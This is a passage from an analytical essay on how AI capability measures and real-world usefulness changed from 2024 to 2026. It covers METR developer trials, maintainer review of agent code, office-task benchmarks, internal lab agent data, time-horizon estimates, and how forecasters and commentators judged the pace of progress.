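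No comparable estimate exists for software. Memorization probably does not explain most of the rise in scores on SWE-bench Verified, because the bug fixes were already public when much weaker models were tested. However, newer models may have memorized more of the fixes. Separately, maintainers might not accept code that passes the benchmark's tests.

Targeting is harder to rule out than leakage. In early 2025, models that were already excellent at final-answer contests wrote poor proofs, so the first gains were narrower than the AIME scores suggested. The detective game is evidence of a broader improvement, because about half of the 2025 rise in its scores was linked to reasoning models. But progress did not measurably accelerate on WeirdML V2, whose restricted conditions laboratories had probably not trained for. The early gain was therefore real, but largest on the kinds of questions that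 laboratories could use for training.

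## Evidence from real work

A model can get better at answering self-contained questions without helping anyone finish a job sooner. Researchers have studied whether people benefit by timing developers at work, asking professionals to judge models' output, and examining how AI companies use their own models. Models have become more useful since 2024, but this improvement seems to have come later than the jump in scores, and it varies greatly between kinds of work.

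### Two trials with software developers

METR ran the best-known trial from February to June 2025, when several systems had already passed 50% on SWE-benchVerified. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools than when they could not (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. The trial covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The developers described each task in advance, METR randomly allowed or banned AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. At 18% less time per task, a developer finishes about 22% more tasks an hour. The new developers took 4% less time,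 with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

The evidence for a change between the trials is somewhat stronger. If these are 95% intervals and the trials are independent, the returning developers' result differs from the first trial's by about 2.3 standard errors, which would happen by chance only about one time in 40. However, the 10 developers who returned may not have been typical of the original group.

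METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

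Leaving a few tasks that AI greatly speeds up out of a trial can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. Other problems make the results harder to interpret in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some also chose tasks that suited the AI's strengths when they had agents, and an hour saved on those may be worth less than an hour saved on the work they would otherwise have done.

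### Would maintainers accept the code?

A software project's maintainers decide which proposed changes, called pull requests or PRs, to merge into its code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

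Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's automatic checks. daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, puts the merge rate 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average. With that gap, an agent that scores 50% would get about 26% of its changes merged.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes as a baseline. If they accepted 70% of the human changes and 35% of an agent's, for example, the agent's adjusted rate would be 50%. Strict reviewing alone therefore does not explain the low merge rate. Many of the rejected changes had passed the tests but broke other code or failed to fix the original problem, and the objections were not mainly about style.

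The agents had only one try, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise the work. METR therefore does not treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. A user who gives feedback may get much more usable code, but has to spend time giving it.

The study is less informative about the trend. If maintainers reject half of every model's passing code, a threefold rise in the score still means a threefold rise in usable code. The scores would exaggerate progress only if the rejected share were growing. METR found weak evidence that it is, since its maintainers' ratings may have improved more slowly than the benchmark scores, but the data include no models from 2026.

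### Freelance projects and office tasks

Two tests from the autumn of 2025 gave nearly opposite impressions of how well AI does paid work.

The Remote Labor Index, from the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as game development, product design and data analysis. A project counts as a success only if a reasonable client would accept the result. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that a panel of 40 judges accepted 2.5% of the work by Manus, the best agent when the index launched, and 0.8% of the work by Gemini 2.5 Pro. About six months later, the best score was still under 5%, according to *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (HCAMag, 2026).

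HCAMag writes that the number had barely moved, but a small change near zero can reflect a fair amount of progress. In log-odds, a rise from 2.5% to 5% would equal a rise from 50% to 67%. The mid-2026 figure also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It is good evidence that agents could rarely complete whole freelance projects at that time, but it does little to show that they weren't improving.

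OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, has about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations, and each takes an expert seven hours on average. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's and choose the better one. The leading models were already close to matching the professionals, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

The two results are compatible. Each GDPval task comes with a clear brief and the necessary files, and requires one piece of work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models seemed weaker in occupations that require building relationships or working out what a client really wants. The scoring also differs. A model can win half of its GDPval comparisons with slightly better work and still make an unacceptable mistake in many of the others. On the Remote Labor Index, a project with one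 such mistake earns nothing.

OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, with 22% fewer output tokens. This suggests continued progress on office work, but it doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

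In *How close is AI to taking my job*, an Epoch AI researcher picked three tasks from their own job that needed planning, creativity or taste, and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each. The researcher deliberately chose tasks that are hard for AI and admits that more effort could have improved the results, so the trial is better at exposing weaknesses than at measuring how much of the job AI can do.

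User feedback can reveal weaknesses that an index made largely of questions with definite answers would miss. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one blogger's reading of mostly negative user feedback.

### Records from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI companies have far more data on real use than any outside study. In September 2026, OpenAI described how its research staff use coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, a person had to intervene at least once.

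A November update gave OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success therefore rose about threefold in seven months, a large gain but smaller than the tenfold rise on SWE-bench Verified in the eight months to July.

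The rates for different kinds of work vary by more than a factor of three. In the table below, the 35% for launching training runs comes from OpenAI's update, and the other four rates come from an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
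|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Some of these differences may come from length, since answering a question probably takes less time than building an environment.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day shows how much that claim depends on human direction and on the tasks being well defined. An agent may complete some tasks of several days and still be unreliable on shorter ones.

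Google DeepMind published similar data with Gemini 4 Argon in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. Another ixbt.com article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that the share of code changes that staff fully delegated to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. AI had written more than three-quarters of the company's production code by then. The gap between those two figures is a reason to read statistics on AI-written code cautiously, because a person may still have specified, corrected and tested the code.

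Argon solved about half of the tasks in an internal Google DeepMind test. The company's assessment of AI's effect on research also drew on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists.

### Do real tasks shrink the time horizon to minutes?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks AI can handle. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

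Naam's benchmark estimates for newer models are indirect. They assume that the 80% time horizon doubles with roughly every five ECI points, as it did among the models METR tested. A horizon 33 times as long as 16 minutes is almost nine hours, more than twice the four hours he gives for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the gap therefore depends on whether the pattern still holds.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the other side of the comparison. The table below is based on typical task times of 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and on METR's S-curve drawn through the two success rates. The last two rows give the horizon after excluding requests that were too unclear or faulty for anyone to complete.

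| OpenAI's data | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March, as reported | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October, as reported | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| October, if 10% of requests were impossible | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| October, if 20% of requests were impossible | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by luck, since he had already adjusted his figure for bad requests and tool errors. It is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If success on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. Even so, an 80% horizon of well under an hour seems right for tasks as OpenAI times them.

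The biggest problem for the comparison is how OpenAI times tasks. METR mostly times skilled people who are new to a task, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would need. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, OpenAI would assign the same job a much shorter time than METR would. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. A tenfold difference would reduce his 33-fold gap to about threefold. If OpenAI's estimates assume a newcomer, however, this would not explain the gap, and the published method does not make clear which they assume.

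Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but a busy researcher may ask for something vague or refer to a file that does not exist. If 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect model succeeds only 80% of the time. Naam says allowing for this does not change his conclusions much. The table supports him on the size of the gap, since 44 minutes is still far from nine hours.

Interventions could lower OpenAI's rates further. Researchers usually correct an agent when they see it going slightly wrong, and the task then no longer counts as one the agent completed alone, even though some of those agents would have recovered without help.

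Naam also argues that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmark one, but the growth looks only somewhat slower. The 80% horizon in the table hardly rises between March and October as reported, but it rises from 19 minutes to 44 if 20% of requests were impossible in both months. The 50% horizon, which lies much closer to the data, grows 2.6-fold. That means it doubles about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months for METR's latest benchmark trend.

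Changes in what people delegate could distort any of these trends. An agent that succeeds on 80% of routine tasks and 20% of ambitious ones has an overall success rate of 65% if three-quarters of its tasks are routine. A better model might succeed on 90% and 40%, but if users trust it more and make three-quarters of its tasks ambitious, the overall rate falls to 52.5%. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work. It also found a notable rise in technical help and monitoring, where agents do best, which would push the average up. The company warns that part of its reported improvement may come from such changes.

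Naam is right that a four-hour benchmark horizon doesn't justify giving models four-hour jobs without supervision. His 33-fold gap is much weaker evidence about ability, because most of it could come from measuring human time differently.

### Why better scores may not save time

Unlike benchmark questions, tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, as Lee notes, and the goal may change along the way. Employees also know things no one has written down, such as which customer complains about delays or why a colleague abandoned the obvious solution last year. A model without that knowledge can do the stated task perfectly and still produce something useless.

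On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of financial and business analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK. Its average success on a single attempt could be as high as 91%, which would be an excellent leaderboard score. But a firm that runs the same analysis every week needs it to be right every time, or needs someone to catch the errors.

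Checking an agent's work is often the most time-consuming part of delegating to it. If a task would take a person three hours and an agent succeeds 46% of the time, as in OpenAI's October figures, delegating saves an average of 83 minutes before subtracting the time spent giving instructions and checking. At March's 23% success rate, it saves 41 minutes. If instructions and checking take an hour, the user loses 19 minutes per task at the March rate and saves 23 at the October rate. A similar switch from losing time to saving it may be part of what happened to METR's developers between the two trials.

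That calculation assumes the user catches every failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. The extra work may also fall on someone else. Jones describes a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, in which 40% said they had received low-quality AI-generated work in the previous month that they or a colleague had to redo. The survey's organisers estimate the loss at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000, or $900 per worker. This rough estimate relies on workers' own accounts and leaves out any time that AI saved.

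Adoption takes time even when access is easy. OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents in January 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher's daily use was worth more than $600 at list prices. By October it was worth $2,400, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 a day. Few firms have staff who know the models as well or can spend as much. Ordinary users also seem to learn gradually. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that people with OpenAI accounts sent about 50% more messages a day after six months than in their first month, and tried twice as many kinds of task.

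### Where usefulness has clearly risen

The clearest gains are in software and technical work where a program or measurement can confirm the result. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves its models to users, cutting serving costs by 20%. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*, Argon found memory savings of more than 300 tebibytes in data-centre monitoring at Google and is helping to move code projects of over 800,000 lines to another programming language. The companies chose these examples and do not say how much human work went into them, but lower costs and freed memory are real benefits.

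The first example comes from the type of work where OpenAI's agents have their lowest success rate, 25%. A low success rate matters little if failures are easy to spot and one success saves a lot of money. Research mathematics is similar, since a computer can check a formal proof. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and the proof is just as valuable even if many attempts failed first.

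AI models have also become better at everyday technical help. OpenAI's researchers now post less often in a main internal support channel, and the company found no sign that the questions had moved to another human-run channel. One team stopped holding its help sessions. These changes are better evidence than the volume of AI-written code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that code shipped per contributor has risen several-fold from its pre-2025 level, but more code is not necessarily better. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, although OpenAI's supply of computing power had grown too.

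Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. These were hypothetical choices by employees of the company that makes the product, and METR has found that developers' estimates of their own speed-up are unreliable. The developers who turned down METR's $50 an hour did give up money, but some may have done so because working without AI had become unpleasant, not because it was slower.

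Much of the recent evidence on work outside the laboratories is anecdotal. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small light-up keyboard into a game console. The model worked out how to control the keys from the code of two existing apps and wrote six playable games on its first try. Mollick also asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce a newsletter for equipment sales staff. A few minutes of play is enough to check whether a game works, but testing whether the newsletter is worth buying requires paying customers.

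## What forecasters expected and how commentators read the speed

Recorded forecasts show how surprising AI progress was, because nobody can adjust them afterwards. Most were too low, though one large survey came close on several 2025 benchmark scores. Commentators have disagreed more widely. Between late 2024 and late 2026, some well-informed people read much the same results as a slowdown, others as a steady trend, and others as an acceleration.

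### Forecasts from before reasoning models

One of the largest surprises came in 2022, two years before o1-preview. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group created the MATH benchmark of competition problems, set up a forecasting contest. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first predictions with the results. The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to rise to 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the record was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

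Timing made the miss on MATH look worse. Google published its 50.3% result on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. But other forecasters didn't expect the jump either. Steinhardt had paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for separate predictions, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

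Forecasters who had taken the surprise seriously did better the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the record on MATH had risen to 69.6% by June 2023. Steinhardt's own forecasts were slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, but GPT-4 scored 86.4% the following March.

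A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
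| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes are related, so they count as fewer than four separate surprises. But the forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

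### Forecasts for 2025

In 2024, three Fields Medalists and an olympiad expert looked at the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*, they expected AI to need several years to solve such problems. People often misread this forecast, which concerned only the hardest problems. OpenAI's announcement that December of a 25% score for o3 did not necessarily refute it, because the score covered the whole benchmark. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, so a model could in principle score 25% without solving any of the hardest.

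The forecast of "several years" was probably still too long. OpenAI published its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two years after FrontierMath came out. The solution took about 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours, according to Live Science, which is far more resources than a benchmark run uses.

The best record of expectations for 2025 is a survey of 421 respondents by AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The figures in brackets are the starting scores after OpenAI announced o3, partway through the survey.

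| Measure | Start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

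The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks, because two errors partly cancelled out. The median forecast was around 30% below the result before the o3 announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. The Epoch AI writer also overreacted to o3. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable.

Respondents expected the odds of success on SWE-bench Verified to grow 2.9-fold from o3's score, but the odds grew 1.7-fold. Some reasoned that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. They were only a little early, since the record was 97% by July 2026. Respondents expected the odds on Cybench to triple, but the odds rose more than eightfold. Several had assumed that laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill.

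The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date and should have been about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct figure. Only 58% of respondents' 80% confidence intervals for revenue contained the result, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

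These respondents were unusually optimistic about how fast AI would progress. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This half predicted the benchmark scores about as well as the respondents who expected such machines later. Much of the disagreement about AI's future therefore seems to be more about what the scores mean than how fast they will rise.

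### Expert panels since late 2025

Experts outside that circle have continued to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

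Five years of expected progress had apparently happened within weeks, but the section had only 15 problems, and the experts' forecasts for 2026 and 2030 were about three problems apart. A reader pointed out that the previous top four models had each solved one problem, three different ones in total, so GPT-5.2's five added only two to the total. That comparison slightly understates GPT-5.2's improvement because it compares one model with the combined results of four.

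In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). (Naam's figure for the same model, four hours, is higher.)

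The experts also gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters' date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight by the end of 2030 requires a doubling only every 23 months, whereas the 50% horizon has doubled every seven months in METR's long-run trend. Even at that faster rate, the 80% horizon would grow from Mythos Preview's result to eight hours by early 2027.

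AI also reached a mathematics milestone earlier than forecasters expected when it solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave this a 60% chance of happening by 2040. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* puts the panel's probability for 2030 at 20%. One such event doesn't prove that 20% was wrong, but it fits a long run of forecasts that were too low.

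### Why bounded scores are hard to extrapolate

Forecasters who extend a straight line on a percentage chart tend to predict scores that are too low early on and too high later. In the earlier example of a test with equally hard questions, the yearly scores were 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A forecaster who extends the line through the first two scores predicts 26% for the fourth year, when the score is 50%. One who extends the line through 50% and 73% predicts 119% for the seventh year, when the score is 95%. The same habit could help explain why forecasters were far too low on MATH in 2021 and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified for 2025.

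Converting scores to log-odds straightens the curve if the questions are alike and the highest achievable score is known, but forecasters know neither when a test is new. Record scores also jump when a company releases a model, as the forecasts for MATH showed. Over longer periods, models get too close to the top of a test for it to measure further progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast the scores of models several years away, because nobody has built tests hard enough for them.

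Analysts who join an old test to its successor must also choose a scale for the scores. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The slope relating gains on MMLU-Pro to gains on MMLU was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in logarithms of the percentages. Depending only on the scale, an analyst could therefore conclude that MMLU-Pro spreads models out about as much as MMLU, somewhat more, or twice as much.

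Time horizons have this problem too, even though they have no maximum. Seven models have results on both of METR's first two task suites, and Costa estimates that a doubling on the old suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.6). Costa originally planned to forecast AI milestones from training compute, but gave up because only seven of the 62 models in the sample had both a compute estimate and a time horizon. METR's time-horizon programme also supplied 73% of the sample's quantitative results, so a mistake in its tasks would affect most of the evidence.

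### From the "wall" to o3

In November 2024 a common question was whether AI had stopped improving. The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg had reported in quick succession that leading labs were having trouble with their next models. Bloomberg reported that an OpenAI model called Orion fell short on coding questions unlike those in its training, a report quoted in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*.

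Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote in *CONFIRMED* that these models had reached diminishing returns, as he had warned since 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "there is no wall". Business Insider took the post as a reply to such fears in *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024).

*OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another laboratory, had said that gains from pretraining on text had plateaued. It also reported that laboratories were turning to inference compute, as in o1. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Brown was partly talking about something different from Sutskever,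 and poker is much narrower than language, but his remark shows why OpenAI's researchers did not think they were stuck.

In TIME's *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI thought that scaling alone might be insufficient and that each tenfold increase in scale needs its own innovations, but he did not expect progress to slow overall.

*Is AI progress slowing down?*, published in December by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor, describes how quickly the industry had changed its view. Until a month earlier, most people in it had believed that making models bigger would keep working for the foreseeable future. According to the summary by Willison (2024), the lack of a convincing leap in the nearly two years since GPT-4 had undermined that belief, and the industry now favoured having models think for longer.

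OpenAI announced o3 a day after Willison posted that summary. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, called o3's score on the test a "step-function increase" in capability. He noted that the GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%, and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3", as quoted by Willison (2024). The comparison with 5% overstated the jump, since purpose-built systems had already passed 40%. But Chollet had designed the test to resist language models, so his change of mind was more persuasive than praise from a laboratory.

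Three days later Willison (2024) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark accepted that larger models had been gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he argued that scaling was still continuing, perhaps on a steeper curve, if one counted the computation used both to train models and to run them.

The excitement cooled once people could use the model. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford calls the December demonstration shocking and the later release slow and underwhelming by comparison. Marcus had narrowed his claim by February 2025, when the title of his post, *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, referred to only one way of improving models.

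### GPT-5 and the return of acceleration

GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025 because they expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and those models had already delivered much of the improvement people were waiting for. Wildeford described GPT-5 as a small step for intelligence, but it was an ordinary step on METR's measure. The time horizon grew from 2 hours with o3 to 3.6 hours with GPT-5 in under four months, which is a doubling about every 130 days, though the uncertainty intervals around both figures are wide.

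Some commentators took GPT-5 as proof that very advanced AI was not close. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* that they offered no evidence except GPT-5 itself. He also quoted Clark, who still thought it would be possible to build a very powerful AI system by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz wrote that he would be very surprised if it happened that fast.

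Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took a middle position. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress was therefore perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by then. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

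By May 2026 the argument had turned to whether a new acceleration had begun with Claude Mythos. Todd thought it was too early to tell, and listed four possible explanations for Mythos's strong results on programming and agent tasks:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging.
- Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat.
- Models were learning general skills of planning and error correction, which would keep speeding up progress on long tasks.
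- AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

He found the first two most plausible. He argued against the last by calculating that if AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, as Greenblatt estimated, overall progress would speed up only about 1.2 times, because research also needs computing power.

In November 2026 METR's report on Anthropic persuaded many people that AI progress was accelerating. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. He was surprised only by other people's surprise. The same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that capabilities would keep improving quickly, but that the pace of their effects would depend on people and organisations. By then even prominent sceptics of the industry's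 forecasts no longer questioned whether AI was still progressing.

### The case for a lasting acceleration

The best argument for a lasting acceleration is that the faster pace has continued for two years across several measures, including Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon. A temporary boost should have begun to fade by now. Clark, Mowshowitz and Todd have defended versions of this view, Todd more tentatively.

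Todd's version is the easiest to check because he named the evidence to watch. Using Anthropic's index, he calculated that Mythos should reach a time horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and six hours at 80%. METR's figures for the preview version were about 16 hours and 3.1 hours. The 16-hour figure is near the limit of what METR could measure, but the 3.1-hour figure clearly fell short of his prediction. Even so, it was twice the record from a few weeks before.

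He also asked whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow towards OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter would compound to 4.7-fold a year, much closer to OpenAI's rate than to tenfold.

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was about two. How much of that doubling AI caused is still in dispute. The date Clark predicted is still a few weeks away, but people at Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with little fully autonomous work so far. That makes his date look too early, though perhaps not by much.

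### The case for a one-off gain

The opposing view is that laboratories found one very productive method whose benefits will run out. The strongest support for this view is Ord's argument about the cost of scaling up reinforcement learning. Greenblatt also considered a version of it, noting that the August 2025 data would fit a single jump at o3 followed by a return to the old pace.

Ge and colleagues argue mathematically that such gains can look like a lasting exponential. They extend a simplified version of their model from two technologies to any number, and prove that the product of the technologies' S-curves grows exponentially at first and flattens only after the last technology has levelled off.

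Growth in their proof slows each time a technology levels off. With three technologies, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and finally to zero. The rate can never rise, because the logarithm of an S-curve climbs more and more slowly. The proof could explain why exponential growth lasted for years, but not why it became faster after 2024. Their fitted model accounts for that acceleration with a separate reasoning term that switches on in September 2024.

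Forecasts of a return to slower growth have done badly so far. Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days for two years. At that rate, it would have grown from GPT-5's 3.6 hours to about 11 hours by May 2026, when METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was 16 hours. Greenblatt also calculated in 2025 that reaching a month-long horizon at 80% success by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and gave that outcome a probability of about 25%. METR's November update put the doubling time at about 110 days, much closer to 96 than to 170.

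That does not rule out a later slowdown. Greenblatt warned that the industry had too little experience with reinforcement learning to be confident that returns would continue.

### The case for an old trend continued by new means

Erdil's remark about innovations suggests a less dramatic reading, in which AI progress has always depended on a series of methods and reasoning training took over when pretraining began to yield smaller gains. The best argument for this reading is that METR's time horizon grew roughly exponentially from GPT-2 in 2019, even as laboratories changed how they trained their models several times.

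This reading held up well against claims that progress had hit a "wall". Sutskever and Marcus had identified a real problem with pretraining, but models kept improving. People who expected researchers to find another way to improve models in 2024 were right, and o1 already used it.

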